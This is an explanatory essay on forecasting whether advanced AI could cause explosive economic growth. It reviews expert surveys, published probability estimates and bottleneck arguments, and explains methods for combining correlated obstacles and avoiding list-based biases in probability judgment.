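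The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary of the survey, groups the economists' other reasons. Some expected human labour to remain a bottleneck in particular sectors. Others thought that shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, would cap growth. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has. Many also mentioned ageing populations, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change.

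Some of these reasons matter more than others for explosive growth. An ageing workforce might lower growth by half a percentage point with or without AI, which helps explain a forecast of 2.5% instead of 3%, but it can't explain why growth would be 3.5% instead of 30%. Limits on energy and construction could make that much difference, but the published explanations include no estimate of their size. Regulation comes up repeatedly as a cause of delay, again without a figure.

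Slow adoption also explains the forecasts for 2025–29 better than those for 2045–49, when the AI in the rapid scenario would have existed for at least 14 years. Still, if adoption takes as long as it did for electricity, the largest gains might come after 2050, so a low forecast for the late 2040s would be consistent with a long delay. One economist instead argued that growth would already have fallen again by 2045–50 if firms adopted AI fastest in 2040–45 and had mostly finished by 2045. The survey covers only two five-year periods, so its forecasts would not show a growth explosion that began and ended between 2030 and 2044.

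Some low figures for growth are unrelated to bottlenecks. One economist entered −100% as the low figure because they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050. The same economist entered 20% for the best case, "material utopia for all", and remarked that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

### Published probabilities of explosive growth

Few people have published an explicit probability of explosive growth. In 2021, Davidson put it at 30% this century. Erdil and Besiroglu considered it about as likely as not by 2100, conditional on AI becoming able to do nearly all human work. In a related survey in February 2026, Bayesian Investor forecast that the American economy would grow by an average of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with an 80% chance of between 11% and 85%. Growth of 32% a year for twenty years would make the economy about 260 times larger, while 3.5% would double it.

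These forecasts have different definitions and conditions:

| Forecast | Output | Growth per year | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | World | 30% | By 2100 | None | 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | World | 30% | By 2100 | AI can do nearly all human work | About 50% |
| Bayesian Investor | United States | 30% on average | 2030–2050 | None | Just over 50% |
| Economists in the survey | United States | 10% on average | 2045–49 | None | 0.9% |
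| Economists in the survey | United States | 10% on average | 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 5.0% |
| AI experts in the survey | United States | 10% on average | 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10.4% |

The first two estimates are closer than they look, because Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% assumes that AI becomes capable enough, while Davidson's 30% does not. In the debate, Besiroglu put the chance of such AI this century at 80%. If that is right and explosive growth requires such AI, Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate becomes 40% overall. Davidson's would become about 38% if it also assumed capable AI.

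Much of the gap between Davidson's forecast and the economists' could come from the dates they cover. Suppose a ten-year explosion has a 30% chance of happening and is equally likely to start in any year from 2030 to 2090. For average growth in 2045–49 to exceed 10%, at least two of those five years would have to fall within the explosion, and the chance of that is only about 6%. Someone who agreed with Davidson could therefore have given an overall forecast much like the median economist's. The rapid-scenario forecasts are harder to reconcile with Davidson's, because in that scenario the necessary AI arrives by 2030, so there is far less reason to expect an explosion only after mid-century.

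Bayesian Investor's disagreement with the other respondents is much larger, mainly because of different views on timing and adoption. Bayesian Investor gave the rapid scenario a 49% chance and expected AI and robots to replace most human labour during the 2030s in both the moderate and rapid scenarios, only a couple of years apart. Bayesian Investor also expects faster adoption. Past technologies spread slowly partly because existing firms had to reorganise and hire people, but capable AI could run new companies that displace those firms. The remaining limit would be how fast factories can build robots, and Bayesian Investor argues that manufacturing can grow by well over 20% a year.

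New companies would not need to be reorganised, but they would still need building permits, electricity and customers. The argument is therefore a better reply to the economists' most common objection than to Clancy's full list. It also comes from one of the survey's most extreme respondents, as Bayesian Investor acknowledges. Superforecasters mostly earned that title by answering geopolitical questions that could be checked within a few years, so their records are weak evidence about who is right about 2050.

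### Shorter forecasts for AI itself

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has since shortened its forecasts for very capable AI sharply, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Everyone who wrote the update now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress a lot. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

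This group's estimates don't translate directly into a probability for the rapid scenario, because the group already expected fast progress before the update and the scenario also requires cheap, dexterous robots. The estimates are still a reason to think the economists' 14% was too low. They matter less for the 3.5% growth forecast, which already assumes rapid progress.

The economists' overall growth forecast would change little if they thought the rapid scenario was more likely. Weighting their median forecasts for the three scenarios by their average probabilities gives growth of about 2.6%. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 50%, and reducing the other two in proportion, increases this to only 3.0%. If they instead forecast 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the same change in probability would raise the overall forecast from 6% to 16%.

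The sister survey, which ran in February and early March 2026, offers some evidence that forecasts of the rapid scenario's probability can change separately from forecasts of growth within it. The median economist gave the scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. Growth forecasts for that scenario changed much less, rising from 3.5% to 4.0% among economists and falling from 4.0% to 3.4% among superforecasters. The two surveys had different respondents, so changes of mind may not explain all of the difference.

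Earlier AI could still affect the conditional forecast, because firms would have more time to adopt it before 2045 and because it might be far better by the end of 2030 than the rapid scenario describes. An economist who pictured AI that only just met the description by then should expect more growth if AI met it three years earlier.

### Hidden constraints or the pull of the trend

The economists may be right for reasons they can't fully state, since a forecast close to past growth accounts for every past bottleneck, including those nobody noticed. Their forecast of 2.5% is also about a percentage point above two official forecasts for growth in the late 2040s, 1.3% and 1.6%, so they were not simply extending official projections.

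But 2.5% is also close to the 2.4% average of the previous five years, which respondents saw on the screen where they entered their forecasts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored people to the past. Superforecasters named historical growth as their main reason, which suggests they relied on it deliberately, but it also makes their agreement with economists less informative. If dozens of people base their forecasts on the same two centuries of growth, those forecasts add little to the historical evidence.

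The narrow range of forecasts for the rapid scenario is the strongest sign of anchoring. Even with machines that surpass people at most mental and physical work, the median economist gave only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s. In the May version of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which include bottlenecks, growth reaches 13% by 2040 if all machines improve as fast as computers have. Someone unsure whether unlisted constraints will prevent such growth should give it more than a small chance. Past growth rates also come from economies short of skilled people, a shortage that the rapid scenario largely removes.

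A follow-up survey could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the growth chart to only half of the respondents and asking everyone what share of tasks machines will be unable to do cheaply in 2045. Economists who expect that share to be 40% have a reason to forecast modest growth, while those who expect 5% would need a different reason.

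## How a forecaster should weigh the argument

A forecaster can turn a list of obstacles into a probability in two ways. If any one obstacle would stop explosive growth by itself, the forecaster needs to estimate the chance that at least one holds. If each would only slow growth a little, the forecaster needs the chance that together they slow it enough to keep it from becoming explosive. Similar lists can give opposite answers under the two methods, largely because obstacles tend to hold or fail together.

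### When one obstacle is enough

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce land and energy, slow automation and unreliable AI, and judged how likely each was to block it alone. If each had a 10% chance of blocking explosive growth and the nine were independent, the chance that at least one would block it would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

Obstacles with a common cause need a more general formula:

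chance that at least one holds = 1 − (chance that the first fails) × (chance that the second fails if the first does) × (chance that the third fails if the first two do) × …

Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI turns out to be very good at solving problems, in which case each of the nine obstacles has only a 2% chance of holding. Otherwise AI is much less useful, and each obstacle has a 42% chance of holding. Each obstacle's average chance is still 10%. But the chance that at least one holds is 17% in the first case and 99% in the second, or about 33% overall. If the nine obstacles always held or failed together, that overall chance would be only 10%.

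Erdil and Besiroglu suggest two such common causes. One is the elasticity of substitution σ, since several objections matter only if tasks are strong complements. The other, which they find most plausible, is how much large numbers of capable AI systems can achieve by working on a problem for a long time. If these systems achieve less than expected, investors have less reason to pay for automation and governments give up less by restricting AI, so several obstacles become more likely at once.

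The correlation between the objections matters a great deal to their conclusion. They rate five of the nine objections "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which they define as 10% to 33%, and the other four "very unlikely", or 1% to 10%. Taking the middle of each range and assuming independence gives a 76% chance that at least one objection succeeds, and so a 24% chance of explosive growth. With a common cause as strong as the one in the example, the 76% falls to 39%, and the chance of explosive growth rises to 61%. Their verdict, that explosive growth is about as likely as not once AI can do nearly everything, lies between 24% and 61%. They explain why the objections should be correlated but do not estimate how strongly.

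### When obstacles add up

In the *Asterisk* debate, Clancy denied that any one bottleneck would be enough to prevent explosive growth, so the relevant probability for Clancy's argument is that enough bottlenecks hold together, not that at least one does. Suppose there are 40 possible constraints, each with a 50% chance of holding up a different 1% of tasks, and that growth does not become explosive if together they hold up more than 25%. This threshold is close to the critical share for a ten-year transition at σ = ½.

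On average, the constraints hold up 20% of tasks. If they are independent, the total usually stays close to 20% and has only about a 4% chance of exceeding 25%. If either all of them apply or none do, the total is either 40% or zero, and the chance of exceeding 25% rises to 50%. Correlation therefore strengthens the sceptic's case here, although it weakened it when one obstacle was enough to prevent explosive growth.

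It can also work the other way. With 60 such constraints the average total is 30%, already over the threshold.

| Obstacles | Chance of blocking explosive growth if independent | If they all hold or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Nine, each 10% likely, any one enough | 61% | 10% |
| 40, each 50% likely to hold up 1% of tasks | 4% | 50% |
| 60, each 50% likely to hold up 1% of tasks | 88% | 50% |

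Correlation among the constraints makes totals far from the average more likely. This raises the chance of failure when the average is below the threshold and lowers it when the average is above. Correlation also limits how much confidence a sceptic can get from a long list. If the constraints were perfectly correlated, the chance of failure would be 50% whether the list had 60 items or 6,000.

Real obstacles are partly correlated. Licensing rules for doctors, lawyers and accountants depend on politics and might loosen in the same decade, but the growing season for wheat has little to do with any of them. Clancy's 80% to 90% confidence that growth will not become explosive makes most sense if obstacles are varied and the average number of tasks they would hold up is well above the threshold for blocking explosive growth.

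### Would the same argument have failed before?

A sceptical argument is flawed if it would also have ruled out things that later happened. Davidson applied this test to the sceptics' case in an exchange with the economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report in 2021. Benjamin Jones had written the 2019 chapter on AI and growth with Aghion and Charles Jones. He thought growth of 30% very unlikely and expected "myriad ongoing bottlenecks".

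Davidson pointed out that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% a year to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, would have a precedent. Benjamin Jones replied that this ratio depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning growth of 300% would have a precedent. He preferred to measure the rise in percentage points, and growth has gained only about three.

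Davidson then imagined two economists in 1600. One notes that growth has already risen from 0.03% to 0.3% and won't rule out another tenfold rise. The other objects that the ancient figures are unreliable and that 3% growth would mean centuries of progress in a decade. The second economist sounds more careful but turned out to be wrong. Davidson conceded that the ratio between growth rates is sensitive to the starting figure, and proposed counting only growth rates that societies had kept up while world output doubled several times.

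This example is a good reply to the claim that bottlenecks will prevent explosive growth forever, but a much weaker reply to doubts that growth will jump within ten years of capable AI arriving. The Industrial Revolution took generations, so a sceptic who predicted every decade from 1600 onwards that growth would not rise tenfold in the next ten years would have been right every time.

It is harder to say what could refute the argument. Clancy expected many obstacles that only insiders could name, and nobody can rebut an obstacle that hasn't been named. Besiroglu's reply has the same weakness because it relies on strong incentives to produce solutions that nobody can name yet. Both claims become testable once they include an estimate of the obstacles' combined effect. A sceptic could predict, for example, that five years after AI can do nearly all office work cheaply, people will still have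 to do at least 30% of today's tasks. If the share turned out to be 10%, the prediction would be wrong even if many obstacles remained.

### Three tests for a scarce resource

Besiroglu was unconvinced by claims about particular materials and proposed three conditions that a resource must meet to seriously limit growth. The economy must depend on it, it must be hard to replace even with advanced technology, and it must be impossible to increase its supply by, say, tenfold even with great effort.

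These conditions work well for a single resource. Erdil and Besiroglu checked land and energy in a similar way. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the earth carries roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. Even if each unit of output still needed as much land as it does now, output could grow by 30% a year for 16 years before the land ran out. Neither limit would prevent a decade of explosive growth, though it might be difficult to build on the land and capture the energy quickly enough.

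The three tests can miss constraints that are small individually but large together. Suppose ten materials are each essential to a separate 3% of output. Each fails the first condition because the economy as a whole does not depend on it, but together they are essential to 30% of output. The tenfold figure is also slightly too low, since an essential input that could increase only tenfold over a decade would limit average growth to 26% a year. And a mine that could eventually supply ten times as much ore may take most of the decade to open.

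Benjamin Jones describes another constraint that these tests were not designed to catch. If AI drove every car, adding more cars would not get anyone to work faster, and could slow everyone down by filling the roads. Driving would no longer need people, but its useful output, getting somewhere quickly, would hardly grow until someone invented a faster way to travel. Counting only the tasks that people still do would miss this bottleneck. Jones thinks mending a broken bone and eating a good meal have similar limits, and transport, health care and restaurants are all large industries.

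To better test whether many small bottlenecks could together limit growth, a forecaster should first check whether anything can replace each input and how much its supply could grow in ten years. The last step should be to estimate the total share of output that needs at least one input that is hard to replace and slow to expand.

### How lists mislead both sides

People judge an event as more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, called this unpacking, and found that spelling out the alternatives to an event makes it seem less likely. Clancy's list unpacks the ways growth could disappoint, so it may make readers too sceptical. A list of ways to get round each bottleneck would make explosive growth seem more likely.

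Experts are also vulnerable to this effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 Stanford doctors read a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them estimated the chances of two named illnesses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50%. The others were given the same list with three more illnesses added, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". In a second test, doctors in Tel Aviv each estimated the chance of one of four possible outcomes for a heart patient. Only one outcome could happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

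The Stanford result partly supports using lists, since doctors who saw only two illnesses may have forgotten about appendicitis. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend describing all the alternatives in similar detail. For growth, that means listing ways round the obstacles as carefully as the obstacles themselves. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) also found the unpacking effect in estimates of the carbon emissions from travel.

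A longer list of causes can make an outcome seem more likely, but giving each cause its own small probability can reverse the effect. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that the chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58%. On an unmarked scale from 0 to 100, people who read about one kind of flea rated the infection's likelihood at 56 on average. Those who read about seven kinds rated it at 61, but the rating fell to 48 when each of the seven had its own small probability. A forecaster who reads that each of 50 obstacles holds up only 0.5% of tasks might therefore underestimate the total, which is 25% if none of them overlap. Adding up the shares on paper avoids both mistakes.

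#### Long chains of conditions

A long list can also distort an explicit calculation. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warned against splitting an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a tiny one. His example was Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reached by multiplying six stages at 50% each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky argues that forecasters don't update enough on earlier successes when they estimate a later stage, overlook other routes to the same result, and avoid probabilities near 100%.

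If explosive growth requires every obstacle to fail, and each has an independent 10% chance of holding, then explosive growth has a 12% chance with 20 obstacles and a 1.5% chance with 40. A sceptic could therefore get almost any answer by splitting obstacles into smaller pieces without lowering the probability that each one holds.

A forecaster could overlook alternative routes when reading Clancy's closing remarks in the debate, though Clancy did not multiply any probabilities. Clancy listed five open questions about Besiroglu's replies: whether AI can learn a lot from parallel experiments, design much better ones, replace some with simulations, create enough wealth to motivate regulatory reform, or weaken workers' political power. Clancy suspected that most paths through these unknowns do not lead to explosive growth. If all five answers had to be yes and each had an independent 50% chance,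 the combined chance would be 3%. But the first three are alternative ways of speeding up research, and the last two are alternative ways of loosening rules. If one yes from each group were enough, the chance would be 66%.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended the method after Yudkowsky used Kaufman's estimate about cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) as a bad example. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps succeeding and saw only one realistic route to success. Businesses also estimate step by step what share of visitors will become customers, and Kaufman argued that this works much better than guessing the total. He agreed that it is hard to fully imagine a world in which several unlikely steps have already succeeded. That difficulty is serious here because if AI has already removed twenty bottlenecks, it is probably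 good at removing them, and the twenty-first deserves a much lower probability of blocking explosive growth than it has today.

TFD described the opposite mistake in the forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. Someone who lists many separate ways for an event to happen, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, will make the event look almost certain. People seldom calculate the combined probability and usually just say there are many ways it could happen. Both sides of the growth debate can argue this way, whether they are listing ways for explosive growth to fail or to succeed.

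#### Time estimates

Lists are more useful for estimating how long automation will take. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. *Backward planning* describes this bias, called the planning fallacy, in personal, academic and work tasks. Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* cites work by Kruger and Evans in which listing the steps of a task led people to give longer and more realistic estimates. Huang (2021) tested listing steps with online workers and did not find that it reduced the bias.

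These studies covered tasks such as finishing a piece of work, so they are only loosely relevant to automating an economy. But they suggest that a forecaster who expects robots, permits and factories to be ready within ten years should write out the steps and look up how long each has taken before. Conversable Economist predicts that AI's effects on output will take a few decades and notes that organisations and politics also have to change. Forecasts based only on AI's abilities leave out these changes.

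#### Many weak arguments or one strong one

The case for explosive growth rests mainly on one strong argument, that investment can multiply AI workers in a way it could never multiply people. The case against it consists of many weak arguments. Ten weak arguments can outweigh a strong one, but only if they are independent. Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds and then learns of ten obstacles, each 1.3 times as likely to appear in a world where growth stays slow as in one where it explodes. The chance of slow growth rises to 93% if the obstacles are independent, but only to 57% if all ten reflect one underlying fact.

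Even a likelihood ratio of 1.3 per obstacle may be too high, because anyone who looks for obstacles to a new technology will find dozens, whether or not it eventually succeeds. If each obstacle multiplied the odds by 1.05, ten independent ones would raise the chance of slow growth from 50% to just 62%. Evidence that an obstacle covers a large share of tasks, or has resisted serious efforts to remove it, should count for much more than the discovery of one more obstacle. The strong argument has a different weakness. It loses most of its force if one of its premises is false, whereas Clancy's case hardly changes if rare earth metals turn out to be plentiful.

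### Using models where there are no data

Clancy's doubts about explosive growth depend as much on distrust of economic models as on the list of bottlenecks. Economists choose simplifications that do little harm under familiar conditions. The further they take a model from those conditions, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. Clancy therefore trusts the models' prediction that growth will speed up, but not their estimates of by how much.

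Clancy also linked this distrust to doubts about AI. If pure reasoning could reliably predict an economy transformed by new technology, then machines with far more reasoning power should be able to transform it. If reasoning is too weak to make that prediction, AI may achieve less than its advocates hope.

The two doubts are only loosely linked, because people often build things whose effects they cannot predict. Engineers developed the aeroplane and the computer without being able to forecast their effects on the economy. AI could likewise learn by running experiments, without working everything out in advance.

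Samuel Hammond gave a more technical version of the objection to models in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). In the simplest model, output depends only on inputs that investment can multiply, including AI workers. If doubling those inputs more than doubles output, growth accelerates without limit. If output slightly less than doubles, growth eventually fades. Hammond calls such models toys and thinks it is a mistake to take their predictions literally.

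Erdil and Besiroglu's version leaves more room for error, because additional AI workers also produce ideas. Growth accelerates if

β + r > 1,

where β is the percentage rise in output from 1% more machines and AI workers, and r is the percentage rise in productivity that eventually follows from 1% more research. They take r = 0.32 from data on American research, so β has to exceed 0.68. Doubling the machines and AI workers would then have to raise output by only about 60%. Hammond doubts that r would stay at 0.32 with vastly more researchers, and expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. At r = 0.1, doubling the inputs would have to raise output by 87%. No data can settle this yet, since nobody has ever multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand.

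Other models also fit the past but predict something quite different. Hammond cites Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that the pace in the United States has changed only once in the past 130 years, around 1930. If that continued, percentage growth would slowly decline between major inventions.

Distrust of models is a reason to widen a forecast, but it does not by itself make 2% growth the safe prediction. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* advises against confidence in any forecast far from 2% unless the forecaster can explain why growth has stayed so close to it. But a pattern that nobody can explain could also end for reasons that nobody foresees. A forecaster can express distrust as a weight on the models. Suppose the chance of explosive growth is 65% if the models are roughly right, as Besiroglu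 estimated, and 2% if past growth is the better guide. Clancy's 10% to 20% then implies a weight of 13% to 29% on the models. Equal weights would give a 34% chance of explosive growth.

#### A base rate for new bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how often history produces a major bottleneck that stops growth from accelerating. By their account, growth has become about thirty times faster since the agricultural era, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten. One such bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped growing in step with output. Going from 3% to 30% growth would take one more order of magnitude. A version of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before, gives

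1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%.

This estimate allows for obstacles that nobody has thought of, which a list cannot do. But it relies on a single case and on the same uncertain ancient growth rates that Benjamin Jones criticised. If early growth was ten times slower than Erdil and Besiroglu assume, the estimate falls to 29%. After considering land, energy and investment, they settled on a figure in their 10% to 33% range, substantially below 40%. The base rate also covers only bottlenecks large enough to stop an acceleration on their own, so a forecaster has to estimate the effect of many small ones separately.

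### Putting the forecast together

A forecaster can begin by sorting the obstacles into two groups. The first contains essential inputs that neither machines nor extra workers can increase, and any one of them might block explosive growth. The second contains obstacles that each hold up a small share of tasks. For these, the forecaster needs a range of values for each of the unautomated share f, σ, and the number of years the transition takes.

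A range of values for σ matters because reasonable people choose very different ones. Benjamin Jones said income would rise by 50% if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, while Davidson, using σ = ⅔, said output would quadruple. With no reallocation of workers, the formula gives Benjamin Jones's figure when σ is about 0.37. If displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, output would triple at that σ and rise eightfold at Davidson's.

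The following probabilities are invented to show the method, and they assume that capable AI has arrived:

| Quantity | Possible values and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Unautomated share f at the end of the transition | 5% (20% likely), 15% (30%), 30% (30%), 50% (20%) |
| σ | ⅓ (40% likely), ½ (40%), 0.71 (20%) |
| Length of the transition | 10 years (50% likely), 20 years (50%) |

For each combination, the forecaster checks whether f is below the critical share. With reallocation, the critical share is 17%, 27% or 47% for a ten-year transition and 3%, 7% or 22% for a twenty-year one, depending on σ. The chance of explosive growth is the total probability of the combinations where f is below the critical share.

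| Version of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Average value of each quantity | Growth of about 20% a year, so not explosive |
| Full ranges, all independent | 37% chance of explosive growth |
| Low f always comes with a fast transition | 50% |
| Unlisted obstacles add 10 percentage points to f, all independent | 24% |
| Both of these changes | 38% |
| Both, with a 20% chance that one obstacle blocks growth alone | 30% |

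Using only the average values would hide a substantial chance of explosive growth. The third row allows for correlation between how many obstacles remain and how long they last, since AI that is good at removing obstacles should leave fewer of them and remove the rest sooner. The last row multiplies 38% by the 80% chance that no single obstacle is enough to prevent explosive growth, based on a figure from the middle of Erdil and Besiroglu's range. These results leave out growth from faster research, which would raise them. They also assume that displaced workers can do the remaining work, and would be lower if many could not.

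A forecaster can base the allowance for unlisted obstacles partly on an estimate of how many there are. Two people who know an industry could list its obstacles separately. If one names 20, the other names 15, and 10 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. They have named 25 between them, so about five are missing. The true total is probably higher, because people with similar backgrounds tend to overlook the same things. The forecaster would still have to estimate what share of tasks the missing obstacles affect.

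#### What should change the forecast

Erdil and Besiroglu end with questions whose answers would change their view. Most of these questions correspond to one of these quantities, and the table shows what different answers would imply.

| Evidence | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Robots able to do most physical work cost little more than the computers that control them | Lower f, so explosive growth is more likely |
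| Governments remove rules sooner when a technology is more valuable | Shorter transition, so more likely |
| AI well above human ability is worth far more than AI at human level | Lower f and a shorter transition together, so more likely |
| Companies keep capable AI out of use because it behaves unreliably | Higher f, so less likely |
| Researchers identify an essential input that cannot grow tenfold in a decade | Higher chance that one obstacle is enough, so less likely |

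Since growth figures will be a late signal, a forecaster should decide beforehand how much earlier evidence would count. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of explosive growth at 30%. The forecaster also thinks the chance that several large countries will let AI practise medicine unsupervised by 2030 is 60% if explosive growth is coming and 20% if it is not. The forecast should then rise to 56% if those countries do so and fall to 18% if they do not.
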